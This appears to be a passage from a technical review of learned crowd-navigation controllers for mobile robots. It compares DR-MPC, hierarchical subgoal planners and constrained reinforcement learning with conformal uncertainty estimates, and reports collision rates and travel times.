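| Controller | Time per loop | Too close to a person, per loop | Too close to the corridor's edge, per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback rule alone | 31.6 s | 1.0 | 0.3 |
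| DR-MPC trained in simulation | 35.1 s | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| The same, with real delays and limits in the simulator | 32.2 s | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| DR-MPC trained on the robot | 29.3 s | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Training on the robot clearly made it faster and kept it inside the corridor, but the benefit to people is much less certain. Over six loops, the averages correspond to about two close approaches for the policy trained on the robot and three or four for the two trained in simulation, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the measured gain seems to come from learning the robot's delays and acceleration rather than how people behave.

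Training on the robot removes the dependence on simulated pedestrians, but the policy may fit the habits of the few people it practised with. Han and colleagues say that these people were familiar with the robot and that nobody stopped to watch or deliberately blocked it. They do not state how often the fallback rule replaced the policy's command on the physical robot. They also do not test the policy without the safety component it was trained with, so their results do not show whether the policy relies on that component.

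### Letting the policy choose where to go

DR-MPC's planner does not account for people, but in a hierarchical system the planner can avoid them itself while the policy sets its next target. Brito and colleagues built such a system, in which a learned policy recommends a subgoal and a model predictive controller drives the robot towards it. According to Zhu and colleagues, training rewards the policy for reaching the goal and penalises it for collisions.

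A learned policy that provides subgoals can make up for the planner's short horizon. Suppose a planner looks 2 s ahead and a group is about to block the left side of a hall in 5 s. The blockage is beyond the planner's horizon, so the planner does not yet avoid the left side. A policy trained on many such groups can provide a subgoal on the right, while the planner still handles braking and steering. HiCrowd divides the work in the same way, with its policy choosing a follow point near people who are heading in the robot's direction.

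The planner acts at every step, so there is no intervention rate to report, but the policy can still come to rely on the planner as it can on a filter. HiCrowd's policy is not penalised for collisions, so its training does not directly favour points that are easy to reach safely. In HiCrowd's tests with replayed pedestrians, the planner did not prevent every collision.

Other hierarchies switch between driving modes. Hosseini Semnani and colleagues use a force-based rule when nobody is nearby. According to Han and colleagues, this rule also takes over when the robot is close to people. The learned policy handles the cases in between. Fan and colleagues' laser-scan robot also switches modes, slowing down and becoming more cautious when something is near.

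Han and colleagues object that a robot that switches to fixed rules can only be as good as those rules, because training does not improve them. If a force-based rule takes over whenever someone is close, the robot's behaviour in the most delicate moments is not learned. This may be an advantage if the rule is reliable, since an engineer can test a fixed rule separately. Dong and colleagues describe a milder form of control, in which the learned part only adjusts a conventional planner's settings.

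### A limit on intrusions during training

A designer can also build the safety limit into the training itself. With an ordinary comfort penalty, the designer sets the price of each close approach and finds out afterwards how many the robot makes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on the total cost of close approaches in a run, and training finds the price. The policy maximises

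reward − λ · cost

and the program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* defines the cost as the robot's intrusion into people's current space and into areas around their predicted positions. Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius of these areas, which is a running estimate of the prediction error. If the target is to contain 90 per cent of actual positions and the adjustment rate is 0.1 m, each position that falls outside its area increases the radius by 0.09 m, and each one that falls inside reduces it by 0.01 m. The radius is stable when one position in ten falls outside.

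In crowds like those in training, the collision rate was 7.3 per cent without the estimates, 5.9 per cent with the estimates as an input, and 2.9 per cent when training also limited intrusions. The average times were 12.9, 13.4 and 17.5 s, respectively. When a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, the collision rates were 25.8, 23.0 and 12.8 per cent, in the same order. In both crowds, the limit on intrusions accounted for most of the drop in collisions and nearly all of the added time.

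The limit applies to the average over training runs, so many good runs can offset a few very bad ones. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) instead adjusts λ according to the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of recent runs. It also replaces the circles around predicted positions with ellipses. If a predictor often misjudges a person's speed but rarely their direction, an ellipse can stretch along their path without blocking the space beside it. The table compares the new policy with the 2025 one.

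| Crowd | 2025 policy, collisions | 2026 policy, collisions | 2025 policy, time | 2026 policy, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7% | 2.2% | 17.5 s | 17.0 s |
| Streams that cross the robot's path | 26.8% | 21.4% | 18.8 s | 17.4 s |
| Streams that merge | 19.9% | 13.3% | 31.7 s | 27.2 s |
| People who speed up on the way | 30.1% | 24.3% | 17.8 s | 17.0 s |

The new policy was safer and faster in the unfamiliar crowds, but it still collided in 13 to 24 per cent of runs there. In every crowd, it also spent more time too close to people than the 2025 policy did.

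The uncertainty estimates missed their 90 per cent coverage target in unfamiliar crowds. In the crossing streams, the ellipses contained a person's next position 81 per cent of the time on average, and the circles 77 per cent. Ten seconds into a run, the figures were 74 and 52 per cent. The estimates grow only after predictions have started to fail, and the program caps their radius at 1 m. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this cap removes the usual guarantee of coverage.

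After training, no component overrides either policy's actions, and λ is no longer used. The policies still need the uncertainty estimates as input. *Towards Generalizable Safety* leaves measuring the intervention rate to future trials on a robot.

Adding a shield might prevent some of the remaining collisions, but probably not all, because people in the crossing streams walked at about 1.8 m/s and the robot's top speed was 1 m/s. With the barrier settings from the first example, the robot could no longer satisfy the condition once one of these people was within 1.9 m and heading straight for it.
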